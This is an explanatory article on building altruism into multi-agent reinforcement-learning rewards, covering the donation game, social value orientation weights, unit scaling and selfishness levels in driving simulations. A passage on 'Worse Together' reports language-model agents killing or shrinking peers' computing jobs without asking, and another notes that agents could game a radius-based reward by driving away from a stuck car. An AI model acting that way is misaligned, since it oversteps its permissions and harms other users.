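# Building altruism into agents' rewards without observing other agents' preferences

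## What does it mean to build altruism into a reward?

A learning agent is a program that improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided only by a number called the reward. In most systems, the reward depends only on how well the agent itself is doing. If a designer makes the reward also go up when other agents do well, the agent will tend to learn to help them without anyone programming that behaviour by hand. Researchers have tried this in small abstract games, in simulated orchards that several agents harvest together, and in simulated traffic, where self-driving cars share the road with human drivers whose temperaments are unknown.

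To care about others' success, an agent seems to need to know what counts as success for them, and perhaps also whether they would care about its success in return. This is difficult because people differ on both, and the owners of other machines may keep this information private. How well an agent can manage without it depends a good deal on which part is missing.

### Agents, rewards and games

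A car on a slip road can merge onto a busy motorway only if the cars already in the lane make room. Suppose a program, called the agent, drives one of the cars in the lane. At every step the agent observes its own speed and the positions of nearby cars, then picks an action such as braking or holding its speed. It then receives a reward, perhaps a small positive number for keeping up its speed and a large negative one for a collision. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time, usually counting later rewards for less than immediate ones. One common method, Q-learning, estimates the total reward that each action leads to in each situation. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action taken a little towards the reward received plus the highest estimated total from the next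 situation onward.

The standard model for several agents acting at once is the Markov game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. On the motorway, the state is the position and speed of every car. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and what the drivers do now. If an agent sees only part of the state, the game is partially observable. Real driving is always partially observable, since lorries block the view and no sensor shows what another driver intends.

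Agents that learn at the same time also make learning harder for one another. Each agent's environment includes the other drivers, so it changes whenever they change their policies. For example, a car may learn that the driver behind it always yields, but that driver may later stop yielding.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own, but it need not be good for anybody. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) designed a merge in which the self-driving cars in the lane can open a gap only if they all work together. If the rest keep the gap closed, a single car that slows down loses time and lets nobody in. For cars that care only about their own speed, keeping the gap closed is therefore an equilibrium, and the merging car stays on the slip road.

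### The donation game

A much simpler game captures the heart of the problem. Two players each decide whether to help the other. Helping costs the helper c and gives the other player b, where b is greater than c. Think of two commuters who use the same junction, each of them on the slip road as often as in the lane: c is the few seconds a driver loses by braking, and b is the longer wait that the merging driver avoids. My payoffs are these:

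| | The other helps | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| I help | b − c | −c |
| I refuse | b | 0 |

This is the donation form of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets c more by refusing than by helping, whatever the other does, so both refuse and get 0. If both helped, each would get b − c, which is 2 when b = 3 and c = 1.

A social dilemma is any situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. In 1975 the psychologist Robyn Dawes required that the selfish choice be the best one in all circumstances, as it is in the donation game. *Value Orientation and Conformity* (Liebrand, Wilke and colleagues, 1986) requires only that it be the best in some circumstances. This wider definition includes the Chicken Dilemma, where refusing to help is the better choice only if enough others help, and the Trust Dilemma, where refusing is better only if too few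 others help. A thoroughly selfish agent will refuse in the donation game whatever it expects others to do, but in a Trust Dilemma it will help once it expects enough help from the rest, so the designer's task there is to get its expectations right.

Learning agents reach mutual refusal without reasoning about strategy. Suppose both start out randomly helping half the time. Each finds that refusing gave it c more reward on average than helping, because the other player was just as likely to help in either case. The learning method therefore shifts both policies towards refusal. As help becomes rarer, each player's average reward falls from (b − c)/2 to 0, but refusing still gives more reward than helping, so the learning continues in the same direction. An agent that remembers earlier rounds could in principle learn to return help, so the argument applies most strongly to strangers.

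Richer games show the same slide. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained populations of 30 agents that played in groups of five. In their game HarvestPatch, apples regrow only while other apples remain nearby, so eating the last apple in a patch destroys the patch permanently. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. Selfish agents learned to stop punishing one another with a beam that reduced their rewards, but they improved no further. Their collective return, the sum of all agents' own rewards over an episode, averaged about 588 in HarvestPatch and −10 in Cleanup. Populations with an entirely altruistic target reached about 1,553 and 564. Populations with a target that weighted self and others equally reached only 666 and 1, little better than the selfish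 ones. Some concern for others was not enough in these games, at least in the form McKee and colleagues used.

### When every agent serves its own user

This is also a problem for AI alignment, the effort to make an AI agent do what its principal (the person or organisation it works for) wants. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. A car that perfectly serves a passenger in a hurry will keep the gap closed. Agents with different principals should meet more often as they take on more work in shared codebases and markets. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the possibility that agents will interact with each other more often than with people.

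*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of language-model agents, in which each agent served one user, with a single agent that served everybody. In one test, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5. Teams achieved 30% and 12% when their members could message one another, and 7% and 2% when they could not.

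Selfishness explains only some of this. In the larger teams, most agents never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a team lead with no jobs of its own raised the scores at every size. Several times per episode, agents built on some other models killed or shrank their peers' jobs without asking, but the group usually scored higher in the episodes where this happened. Giving weight to others' outcomes in an agent's reward addresses greed, but it is less clear that it would fix inaction or poor coordination.

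### Altruism as a number

The designer's remedy is to change the agent's reward without changing the game. The reward becomes the agent's own outcome plus w times the other player's outcome, where w is the altruism weight. A selfish agent has w = 0. With w = 1, helping in the donation game changes the agent's reward by b − c, which is positive whatever the other player does, so the agent learns to help. The outcomes themselves stay the same, so the driver who brakes still loses the same few seconds. McKee and colleagues describe this with two terms from interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology. The "given matrix" holds the payoffs set by the rules of the game, and the "effective matrix" holds those payoffs as a particular player weighs them.

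Many researchers write the weight as an angle, called the social value orientation (SVO). The agent's reward is then its own outcome times the cosine of the angle plus the others' outcome times the sine. At 0° the agent is selfish, at 45° it counts others exactly as much as itself, and at 90° it cares only about them. Below 0° it is competitive and gains from others' losses. The weight w is the tangent of the angle, so the two notations agree wherever both apply, but only the angle can describe an agent that ignores its own outcome, because w would have to be infinite.

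The angle comes from research on people. In 1973, Griesinger and Livingston proposed a geometric model in which a single parameter stood for the relative weights a person puts on their own and another player's outcomes. In 1988, Wim Liebrand and Charles McClintock turned the idea into a computerised test called the ring measure. UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values* describes a version in which a person makes 24 choices, each time picking one of two ways to divide gains and losses between "me" and "other".

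An earlier version, which Liebrand and colleagues used in 1986, shows how the choices become an angle. Each question offers two neighbouring points on a circle centred at the origin of a graph, with money for oneself on one axis and money for a stranger on the other. For instance, the options might be $3.30 for oneself and $7.90 for the stranger, or $6.00 for each. A pure altruist takes the first, while a selfish person or someone who wants the largest combined total takes the second. After 32 such questions on two circles, the experimenters total the money the person chose for themselves and the money they chose for the stranger. The two totals define an arrow from the origin, and its angle is the person's orientation.

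People vary widely in their measured orientations. Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024), in *Wherefore art thou competitors?*, analysed 8,021 people, mostly students, from 31 countries and regions, who had each taken two different tests. A newer test with sliding scales classified 56% of them as prosocial, 42% as individualist and 3% as competitive. The other test, which offers three fixed options per question, failed to classify about one person in six. Of those it did classify, 54% were prosocial, 32% individualist and 14% competitive. The two tests agreed on 70% of the people they both classified. The finding that slightly more than half of people are prosocial seems solid for student samples. The share classified as competitive depends heavily on whether the questions let people choose to beat others.

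A designer cannot read the weight w directly off even a good measurement. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced the sliding-scale test. When 46 people retook it after a week, their angles correlated at 0.915 between the two sittings, compared with 0.599 for the ring measure, so the sliding-scale test is much more consistent. But its questions do not cover the whole circle evenly, and a perfect altruist scores 61.39° on it, not 90°. Using the tangent of that score as w would imply that this altruist still cares a fair amount about their own payoff. The angle also predicts behaviour only modestly. When 100 other people took the test and then played a single anonymous Prisoner's Dilemma for money, their angles correlated with their choices at 0.239, which accounts for about 6% of the variation.

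### Four things an agent may not know

The self-driving car could use several kinds of information about the drivers around it, some of which are easier to do without than others.

In the mildest kind of ignorance, an agent doesn't know the others' preference parameters, meaning how much each driver cares about anyone else. Toghi and colleagues start from this case. The human drivers in their simulations differ in social value orientation (SVO), so a self-driving car cannot tell whether the driver behind it is an ally or a foe.

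The next thing to consider is the rewards that the other agents receive. A software agent stores its reward in memory and could broadcast it, but a human driver has no such number to send. A designer can often use a performance measure instead, which is an observable quantity, such as speed, that stands in for how well the driver is doing.

That works only if the designer knows what the others value. A driver with a sleeping child in the back may prefer a smooth ride to a fast one, in which case speed is the wrong measure of that driver's reward. Not knowing what others value is a bigger problem than not observing their rewards. Someone who knows what drivers value can often work out their rewards from what is visible on the road, but a record of past rewards is little help in new situations. A person's social value orientation angle doesn't fully determine what they want either. Among 79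 consistently prosocial people whom Murphy and colleagues examined, 54% leaned towards equal shares and 45% towards the largest total, although the main test would classify all of them as prosocial.

The hardest thing to know is what the other agents are about to do. This depends on what they value, how much they care, and what they expect everyone else to do. Liebrand and colleagues had students play social dilemmas in groups of eight and, after the third round, told them falsely either that most of the group had cooperated or that most had refused. Players who believed that most had refused then refused more often themselves, even though the payoffs had not changed. Even a correct forecast of what agents will do goes out of date if they are still learning.

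These kinds of ignorance cause different problems. To compute a reward that includes others' outcomes, the training program needs those outcomes or a stand-in for them, but not anyone's SVO. To act well on that reward, the agent needs some idea of how others will respond, because braking for a merging car doesn't help if the car behind swerves into the gap. Readers have to check each experiment to see what information its agents actually received.

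Methods described as working without knowledge of others' preferences usually hide only some of the four. In Toghi and colleagues' simulations, the human drivers' SVO and the actions of other cars are hidden, but the self-driving cars share data such as speed, location and heading by radio. The designers have also already defined a good outcome as a safe merge, no collisions, and as much distance as possible covered by all vehicles. McKee and colleagues' agents see only a small area of the game around them and no labels that reveal anyone's orientation, yet the social term in their reward, the part that depends on how others are doing, is calculated from the true rewards of all the other players. Du and colleagues describe a stricter setting, in which each agent's reward function may be confidential but the goal is still to raise the average reward. Agents in that setting need some way to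 communicate to make up for what they cannot see.

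## How is a reward that mixes own and others' performance built?

To reward a self-driving car for making room for others, a designer needs a performance measure for the car and one for each of the other vehicles. The designer also needs a rule for combining the others' measures into a single number, such as adding them up, and a weight that determines how much this number counts relative to the car's own performance. If the vehicles share a particular goal, such as getting a car off the slip road, the designer can also add a bonus for reaching it.

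None of this requires knowing the others' preference parameters. But each choice affects how much the car will give up for others, and some choices that look like minor details matter more than the weight.

### One weight, several notations

With two drivers, the agent's reward is x + wy, where x is the agent's own outcome and y is the other driver's. The reward can also take the form x cos φ + y sin φ, where φ is the SVO angle whose tangent is w. The second form is the first multiplied by cos φ, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy.

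Game theorists usually mix an agent's own outcome with total welfare, which is the sum of everybody's outcomes, including the agent's own. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) gives the agent's own outcome a share of 1 − g and total welfare a share of g. The agent's own outcome appears in both parts, so its weight is (1 − g) + g = 1. The other driver's weight is g, so w = g. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) adds a times total welfare to the agent's own outcome. The agent's outcome counts 1 + a times and the other driver's a times, so w = a/(1 + a).

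Apt and Schäfer also covered two older models. In the 2010 model by Caragiannis and colleagues, the social part counts only the other agents' outcomes, which get a share of d, while the agent's own outcome gets 1 − d. Chen and Kempe's 2008 model mixes the agent's own outcome with average welfare, using a share b. The last column of the table shows how the agent's reward changes if it loses 2 by helping and the other driver gains 6.

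| Reward for two drivers | Altruism weight w | Setting that gives w = 0.5 | Change in reward from helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + wy | w | w = 0.5 | 1 |
| x cos φ + y sin φ | tan φ | φ = 26.6° | 0.89 |
| (1 − g)x + g(x + y) | g | g = 0.5 | 1 |
| x + a(x + y) | a/(1 + a) | a = 1 | 2 |
| (1 − d)x + dy | d/(1 − d) | d = 1/3 | 0.67 |
| (1 − b)x + b(x + y)/2 | b/(2 − b) | b = 2/3 | 0.67 |

The agent helps in every case, but the size of the gain varies. Most learning methods make larger adjustments when rewards are larger, so a researcher who switches notation may also have to change the learning rate.

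A setting of 0.5 gives other drivers a different weight depending on the parameter. With d = 0.5, the agent counts the other driver as much as itself, with g = 0.5 half as much, and with a = 0.5 a third as much. With b = 0.5, the weight is also a third when there are two drivers, but with 24 drivers, each of the others counts only 4% as much as the agent. Du and colleagues divide by the number of agents once too often when they restate Chen and Kempe's formula, because they have already defined social welfare as the mean reward per agent. Taken literally, their version would cut the 4% to less than 0.2%.

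In the forms built on total welfare, w also cannot exceed 1, however large g or a becomes. Chen and colleagues accept this limit because they take altruism to mean caring about others' costs at most as much as one's own. To make an agent care more about others than about itself, a designer needs an angle above 45° or d above 0.5.

In all these forms, x and y are outcomes before anyone's altruism is counted. Suppose instead that driver A's reward included B's whole reward, including its altruistic part, and B's reward included A's. With two drivers, A's reward is still proportional to x + wy, where w is A's own weight, as long as the two weights multiply to less than 1. With three drivers, A's effective weights also depend on how altruistic the others are. If A puts a weight of 0.25 on each of the others' whole rewards and both of them are selfish, A's effective weight on each one's outcome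 is 0.25. If they are as altruistic as A, it rises to one third. A reward defined in this circular way would need everyone's preference parameters, which is a good practical reason to use plain outcomes.

### Whom to count, and how much

With more than two agents, the designer has to combine the others' outcomes, either by adding them up or by taking their mean. With w = 0.5 and 20 other cars, each car's outcome in the sum counts half as much as the agent's own, and all of them together count ten times as much. If the designer takes the mean, each counts a fortieth as much. In a group of fixed size the choice hardly matters, because a weight on the mean can be converted to a weight on the sum. In McKee and colleagues' groups of five, a weight of 1 on the mean of the other four equals a weight of 0.25 on their sum.

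The number of cars on a road keeps changing. If the reward sums the other cars' speeds, heavy traffic makes the car more self-sacrificing, because its own speed is weighed against the speeds of more cars. If the reward uses their mean, a driver who needs a gap counts for less when more cars are nearby. The sum seems better in principle, since the value of letting a driver in does not shrink when others are around. The mean keeps the reward within a steadier range, which makes learning easier.

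Designers rarely include every other agent's performance in the reward. Du and colleagues report that Hostallero and colleagues (2020) included only the rewards of agents within view, and argued that this helps with credit assignment, which means working out which action led to which reward. For example, a car five kilometres away may brake for reasons unrelated to the agent, so including its lost speed would only add noise to the agent's reward.

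Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, combined each simulated vehicle's own reward with the mean reward of the vehicles within a fixed radius, weighted by an SVO angle. As printed, their definition of that mean includes the vehicle itself, at distance zero, so its own reward would still count even at 90°, where all the weight is on the mean. They trained separate estimates of a vehicle's own future reward and its neighbourhood's, then mixed them. This works because the mix is linear, so the estimate of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the estimates.

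When the mean covers only cars within a radius, a vehicle can raise it by driving away from a stuck car until that car is no longer counted. Dividing each car's contribution by its distance removes the sharp boundary, but the agent can then raise its social reward by moving closer to a fast car without helping it. The agent's own safety penalties have to be strong enough to prevent that.

Designers can also give different groups different weights. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) uses four weights, applied to the car's own travel time, the average for its own group (for instance, all the self-driving cars), the average for the other group, and the average for everyone. A "collaborative" car puts half the weight on itself and half on its own group. A "social" car puts half on itself and half on everyone. If the average for everyone covers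 99 vehicles, including the social car itself, each other vehicle counts 1% as much as that car, so it would accept a minute's delay only if this saved the others more than 100 minutes in total.

A more precise approach counts only the agent's own effect on others. The social term in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) is the marginal cost that a car's choice of route imposes on other drivers, so the car is not penalized for jams it had no part in. The drawback is the computation required, because the table of marginal costs grows exponentially with the number of cars. Ten cars with two routes each have 1,024 combinations of choices, and twenty have over a million.

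### Rewards that compare agents

In a weighted sum, an extra unit for the other driver is always worth w to the agent, whichever of them is better off. Inequity aversion works differently. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took the formula from behavioural economics. For agent i among N agents with rewards r:

reward of i = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

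Both sums run over the other agents j. The α term penalises being behind, which Hughes and colleagues loosely compare to envy, and the β term penalises being ahead, which they compare to guilt.

No single altruism weight can reproduce this. With two agents, one that is ahead has a reward of (1 − β)x + βy, which is the same as w = β/(1 − β). One that is behind has (1 + α)x − αy, so w = −α/(1 + α). Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With those values w is about 0.05 when the agent is ahead and −0.83 when it is behind, so the same agent is faintly generous or strongly spiteful depending on the score. (The spite can still help the group, because it leads agents to punish those who cheat.)

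Comparing rewards step by step is also a problem because an agent that picks an apple is ahead for that step, then behind as soon as another agent picks one. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals in which older rewards count for less. If the total shrinks by 10% per step, for example, an apple picked ten steps ago counts for about a third of an apple. They also let every agent observe everyone's running total, so these agents knew far more about the others' rewards than a driver does.

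McKee and colleagues' "SVO" agents are closer to this family than their name suggests, because their reward is not the weighted sum from the table. It is the agent's own reward minus a penalty proportional to the gap between a target angle and the actual angle, whose tangent is the others' mean reward divided by the agent's own. Suppose the agent can choose between 5 for itself and 5 on average for the others, or 4 for itself and 10 for the others. A weighted sum at 45° favours the second option, which has the larger total. McKee and colleagues' 45° agent prefers the first, because its own reward is higher and the angle is exactly on target. Their finding that populations with a 45° target did little better than selfish ones is therefore weak evidence about agents that value others' outcomes as much as their own.

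Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, put altruism and fairness into one formula:

reward = (s·x^ρ + (1 − s)·y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here s is the share of weight on oneself and ρ controls the concern for fairness. At ρ = 1 the formula is a plain weighted sum with w = (1 − s)/s, and lower values of ρ favour whoever is worse off. (The paper gives ρ = 0 as the value for no concern about inequality, but the formula does not support this.) For example, with equal shares and ρ = 1, an outcome of 9 and 1 scores 5, while an outcome of 4 and 4 scores 4. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes a geometric mean, and the unequal outcome scores 3 while the equal one still scores 4. In the limit of very negative ρ, only the smaller number matters, so the unequal outcome scores 1 and the equal one 4.

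The same family works for whole groups. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses it to range from the average, through the geometric mean (also called Nash welfare), to the minimum. When the formula isn't a plain sum, the designer has to decide whether to apply it before or after averaging rewards over time. Suppose two cars take turns, so that each gets 9 on half its trips and 1 on the other half. The geometric mean on each trip is 3, so taking turns scores worse than both cars getting 4 every time. But each car averages 5 over many trips, and the geometric mean of those averages is 5, so taking turns scores better if the formula is applied to the averages.

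### A driving reward in full

Toghi and colleagues combine most of these choices in the reward for their self-driving cars. Leaving out the merge bonus for a moment, it is:

R = r cos φ + C sin θ sin φ + S cos θ sin φ

The egoistic term, r cos φ, covers the car's own driving: distance travelled, average speed, and a penalty for changes in acceleration. C adds up the performance of the other self-driving cars that the car can detect, and S does the same for human drivers. Toghi and colleagues call altruism between machines "cooperation" and altruism towards human drivers "sympathy". As before, φ sets the balance between self and others, while another angle, θ, divides the altruism between the two groups. At 45° they get equal shares, and at 90° human drivers get nothing. Toghi and colleagues separate the groups because the self-driving cars all run the same policy and will reciprocate, whereas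 a human driver may not.

Each human driver k contributes uₖ/(η·dₖ^ψ) to the sympathy term. Here uₖ is a measure of how well that driver is doing, such as speed, dₖ is the distance to the agent, and η and ψ are constants. Putting this into the formula and dividing by cos φ gives the altruism weight on a single human driver:

w = tan φ × cos θ / (η·d^ψ)

A driver 10 metres away counts five times as much as one 50 metres away if ψ = 1, and 25 times as much if ψ = 2. The paper's table of settings lists neither ψ nor η, so readers can't work out from it how much weight a car's reward gave any particular driver. The angles alone are misleading, because with φ and θ both at 45° and ψ and η both equal to 1, a human driver 10 metres away counts only 7% as much as the car itself.

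The last part of the reward is the merge bonus, a fixed half point before weighting, which is added when the merging vehicle gets into the lane. The bonus belongs to the sympathy term if a person is driving that vehicle, and to the cooperation term otherwise. Toghi and colleagues say that it has roughly ten times the effect of the other parts and dominates training. The cars therefore learned mainly from a specific reward for getting one vehicle onto the motorway, although the formula looks like general concern for other drivers.

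The bonus also complicates comparisons between selfish and altruistic cars. Because it is part of the social term, a car with φ = 0 never receives it, and a car with θ = 90° does not receive it when a person is driving the merging vehicle. Comparing such cars with fully altruistic ones therefore tests both the effect of concern for how well other drivers are doing and the effect of a direct reward for the outcome the experimenters later measured. Separating these effects would require selfish cars that receive the bonus or altruistic cars that do not.

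A follow-up, *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022), made the formula more general. Both groups of vehicles and the bonuses now count for less with distance. Each vehicle and each goal can also have its own weight, so a designer could give an ambulance priority. The formula rescales speed, crashes and other measures to a common range before weighting them.

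### A weight means nothing without units

That rescaling can change what a car does. Suppose a car with φ and θ at 45° could slow down by 1 metre per second so that a human driver 10 metres away could go 10 metres per second faster. With the same constants as before, and speed as the only measure, the car loses about 0.71 and gains 0.5, so it keeps its speed. If a programmer records the other driver's speed in kilometres per hour instead, the same improvement becomes 36 units, the social gain becomes 1.8, and the car slows down. The traffic is the same and the SVO angle is still 45°, but the effective weight on the other driver is 3.6 times as large. Measuring the distance in kilometres instead of metres would multiply that weight by 1,000.

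An altruism weight is an exchange rate between two measures, so it has no meaning apart from their units. Two experiments that both report an angle of 45° may therefore have trained agents with very different degrees of altruism. Apt and Schäfer prove that their measure of how much altruism a game needs stays the same when every payoff is multiplied by the same positive number, but their result does not cover multiplying only one player's payoffs.

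Even when all speeds are converted to the same unit, a gain of 10 metres per second may mean a great deal to one driver and little to another. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility, and in the 1930s Lionel Robbins famously objected to treating such comparisons as scientific. A common response is to rescale everyone's outcomes to the same range. According to *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019), this stops people from overshadowing others by reporting enormous utilities. But it also assumes that the best and worst possible outcomes are equally far apart for everybody, so a driver taking someone to hospital counts no more than one going to buy milk.

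Nash welfare compares options by their geometric mean, so the ranking doesn't depend on the units used for each reward. Suppose the agent can choose between speeds of 20 for itself and 9 for the other driver, or 15 and 13. An equally weighted sum favours 20 and 9, by 29 to 28. If the program converts only the other driver's speed to kilometres per hour, the sum favours 15 and 13. The geometric mean favours 15 and 13 either way, because changing a unit multiplies both options' means by the same factor. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists this as a practical advantage, since nobody has to tune the relative scales of the rewards. However, every outcome must be positive, and the scale must have a meaningful zero, because adding 100 to one driver's score in both options can change which has the larger geometric mean, though not which has the larger sum.

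Each kind of formula relies on a different comparison between people. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) distinguishes comparisons of level, unit and zero. A weighted sum requires comparable units, because the agent has to know whether one driver's gain is bigger than another's loss. Inequity aversion also requires comparable levels, because the agent has to know who is better off. Nash welfare requires a meaningful zero for each person but no common unit. Inequity aversion is the most demanding of these for a designer who knows little about the other drivers.

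Money is another candidate for a common unit. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes stating driving rewards in a currency. Designers would then at least have to say how many minutes of delay they would accept to avoid a given risk of a crash. But if the amounts reflect what people would pay, rich drivers count for more than poor ones.

### When speed stands in for what a driver wants

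Even a perfect exchange rate helps only if the measure captures something drivers care about. *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021), from an earlier version of the same project, describes a human driver's utility as unknown, subjective and changeable. The cars estimate it from what they can observe, such as speed.

Speed alone leaves out much of what makes a drive good or bad. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle and the passengers' experience. Toghi and colleagues' cars account for some of this in their own driving, since they lose reward for jerky acceleration. But if speed is the only measure for the human drivers, a car that makes the person behind brake hard loses reward only for that person's lost speed, not for the fright. A car would even gain reward for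 pressuring a nervous learner into going faster.

Measures that usually correlate with good driving can fail badly when an agent tries to maximise them. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that at least 13 used rewards that included rules of thumb about how to drive as well as the results drivers want. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. They advise rewarding outcomes and leaving the method to the agent. Successful merges and avoided crashes fit this advice better than speed does, because nearly everyone on a slip road wants to merge safely.

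*SocialDriveGen* (2025) takes the criticism further. Models based on SVO usually apply the weight to another driver's entire reward, which mixes values such as safety and comfort with that driver's goal for the trip. An observer can reasonably assume that other drivers want to be safe, but usually cannot see where they are going. A single angle also fails to distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about anybody's safety, including their own. A car that counted only others' safety and comfort would have less to guess, but it would have no reason to help them get where they are going. On a slip road, an observer can infer a driver's goal from the layout. But a car in the lane nearest an exit may be about to leave the motorway or carry on, and Valiente and colleagues' bonus for a successful exit works only if the training program already has that information.

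## How much weight on others makes cooperation stable?

Once a designer has decided how to measure others' outcomes, and in what units, the main number left to set is the altruism weight w. In the donation game, helping lowers the agent's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, so it changes the agent's reward by wb − c. The agent does better by helping if w is greater than c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, w has to exceed 1/3, which is an SVO angle of about 18.4°, so an agent can care about the other player much less than about itself and still help.

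The threshold is the same whatever the other player does, so an agent with w = 0.4 will help even someone who always refuses to help. An agent with w = 1/3 exactly is indifferent, so mutual help is an equilibrium, but the rewards give a learner no incentive to reach it. At w = 0.34, just above the threshold, helping improves the agent's reward by only 0.02 per round. A learner could easily miss this difference if its rewards are noisy, so a designer should set w clearly above 1/3.

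### The selfishness level

The weight needed differs between games. Apt and Schäfer add total welfare, multiplied by a number *a*, to every player's payoff. They measure how much altruism a game needs by its selfishness level, the smallest *a* at which at least one outcome with the highest total welfare becomes a Nash equilibrium.

To calculate the selfishness level, we start from a best joint outcome and consider every way one player could deviate. If a deviation gains the player G and reduces total welfare by L, the player has no reason to deviate when aL is at least G, so a must be at least G/L. For the outcome to be stable, a must be at least the largest G/L among the deviations. If a game has several best outcomes, the selfishness level is the smallest a that makes any of them stable. In the donation game, a player who stops helping gains 1 and the other loses 3, so total welfare falls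 by 2. The selfishness level is therefore 1/2, which is the same as w = 1/3.

If a player can gain by moving from one best outcome to another, L is zero and no amount of altruism will make the first outcome stable. This happens in Matching Pennies, where one player always wins what the other loses. A finite game with only one best outcome has a finite level.

Adding the same constant to every payoff doesn't change the selfishness level. Suppose each player in the donation game also gets 10 for turning up. The total payoff rises from 4 to 24 for mutual help and from 0 to 20 for mutual refusal, which changes the ratio between them to 1.2. But the selfishness level is still 0.5, because each player's gain from refusing and the resulting loss to the group are the same as before.

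The level also applies when a designer can redistribute real payoffs but can't change what the players care about. Apt and Schäfer rescale the altered payoffs so they add up to the original total. In the donation game, each player then keeps three quarters of its own payoff and receives a quarter of the other's. Two entirely selfish players who shared their payoffs this way would be just willing to help each other.

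The table gives the level for several standard games. The last column converts it into the weight w on each other player's payoff.

| Game | What each player chooses | Selfishness level | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game with n players | Whether to pay c to give b to every other player | c/(b(n − 1) − c) | c/(b(n − 1)) |
| Public goods game | How much to pay into a pot, which the organiser multiplies by m and divides equally | (1 − m/n)/(m − 1) | (n − m)/(m(n − 1)) |
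| Traveler's Dilemma | A number from 2 to 100; both get the lower number, and whoever named it takes k from the other | (k − 1)/2 | (k − 1)/(k + 1) |
| Tragedy of the commons | How much to take of a resource that loses value with use | Infinite | 1 |
| Cournot competition | How much of a product to make | Infinite | 1 |
| Bertrand competition | What price to charge | Infinite | 1 |

### Why equal concern can fail

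More players make cooperation easier in the donation game, because each act of helping benefits more people, but harder in the public goods game, because the players split the same benefit into smaller shares.

Suppose ten players each have some money, and an organiser doubles whatever they pay into a pot and splits it equally among them. Each unit paid in gives every player 0.2, so the contributor loses 0.8 and the other nine gain 1.8 between them. Selfish players pay nothing, although all ten would double their money if everyone paid in everything. A player who holds back one unit gains 0.8 and lowers total welfare by 1, so the selfishness level is 0.8/1 = 0.8.

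If the reward includes the sum of the others' payoffs, w must exceed 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. If it includes their mean, contributing one unit raises the social term by only 0.2, so w must exceed 0.8/0.2 = 4, an angle of about 76°. An agent at 45°, which counts the others' mean payoff as much as its own, would lose 0.8 and gain 0.2 from each unit it contributed, so it would contribute nothing. With 100 players, the required weight on the sum is still just under 0.5, but on the mean it is 49, an angle of almost 89°.

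Averaging has the same effect when a car could let another one merge. Suppose c = 1, b = 3 and the reward covers 20 other cars. The weight on the sum must exceed 1/3, as before, but the weight on the mean must exceed 6.7. A designer who averages over neighbours and sets the angle to 45° may believe the cars are very considerate, but they will never make room.

### What an infinite level means

Apt and Schäfer interpret an infinite level to mean that no share of total welfare, however large, will get the players to choose a best joint outcome. This is correct, but the problem is less serious than it sounds.

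In their version of the tragedy of the commons, each unit a player takes is worth 1 minus the total amount taken, so total welfare is highest when the players together take half the resource. If two players take a quarter each and one then takes 0.01 more, that player gains 0.0024 and total welfare falls by 0.0001, a ratio of 24. If the player takes only 0.001 more, the ratio is 249. As the extra amount shrinks, the loss in welfare shrinks faster than the player's gain, so the ratio has no upper limit and no finite a prevents every small deviation.

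Small deviations do little harm, though. In the same game with ten players, selfish players who use the resource equally take 91% of it in equilibrium and get 33% of the highest possible welfare. With w = 0.5 they take 65% and get 92%, and with w = 0.9 they get 99.8%. The infinite level means only that the exact optimum requires w = 1, and even that depends on players being able to make arbitrarily small changes. If players in the two-player game could only change their use in steps of 0.01, the level would be 24, or w = 0.96.

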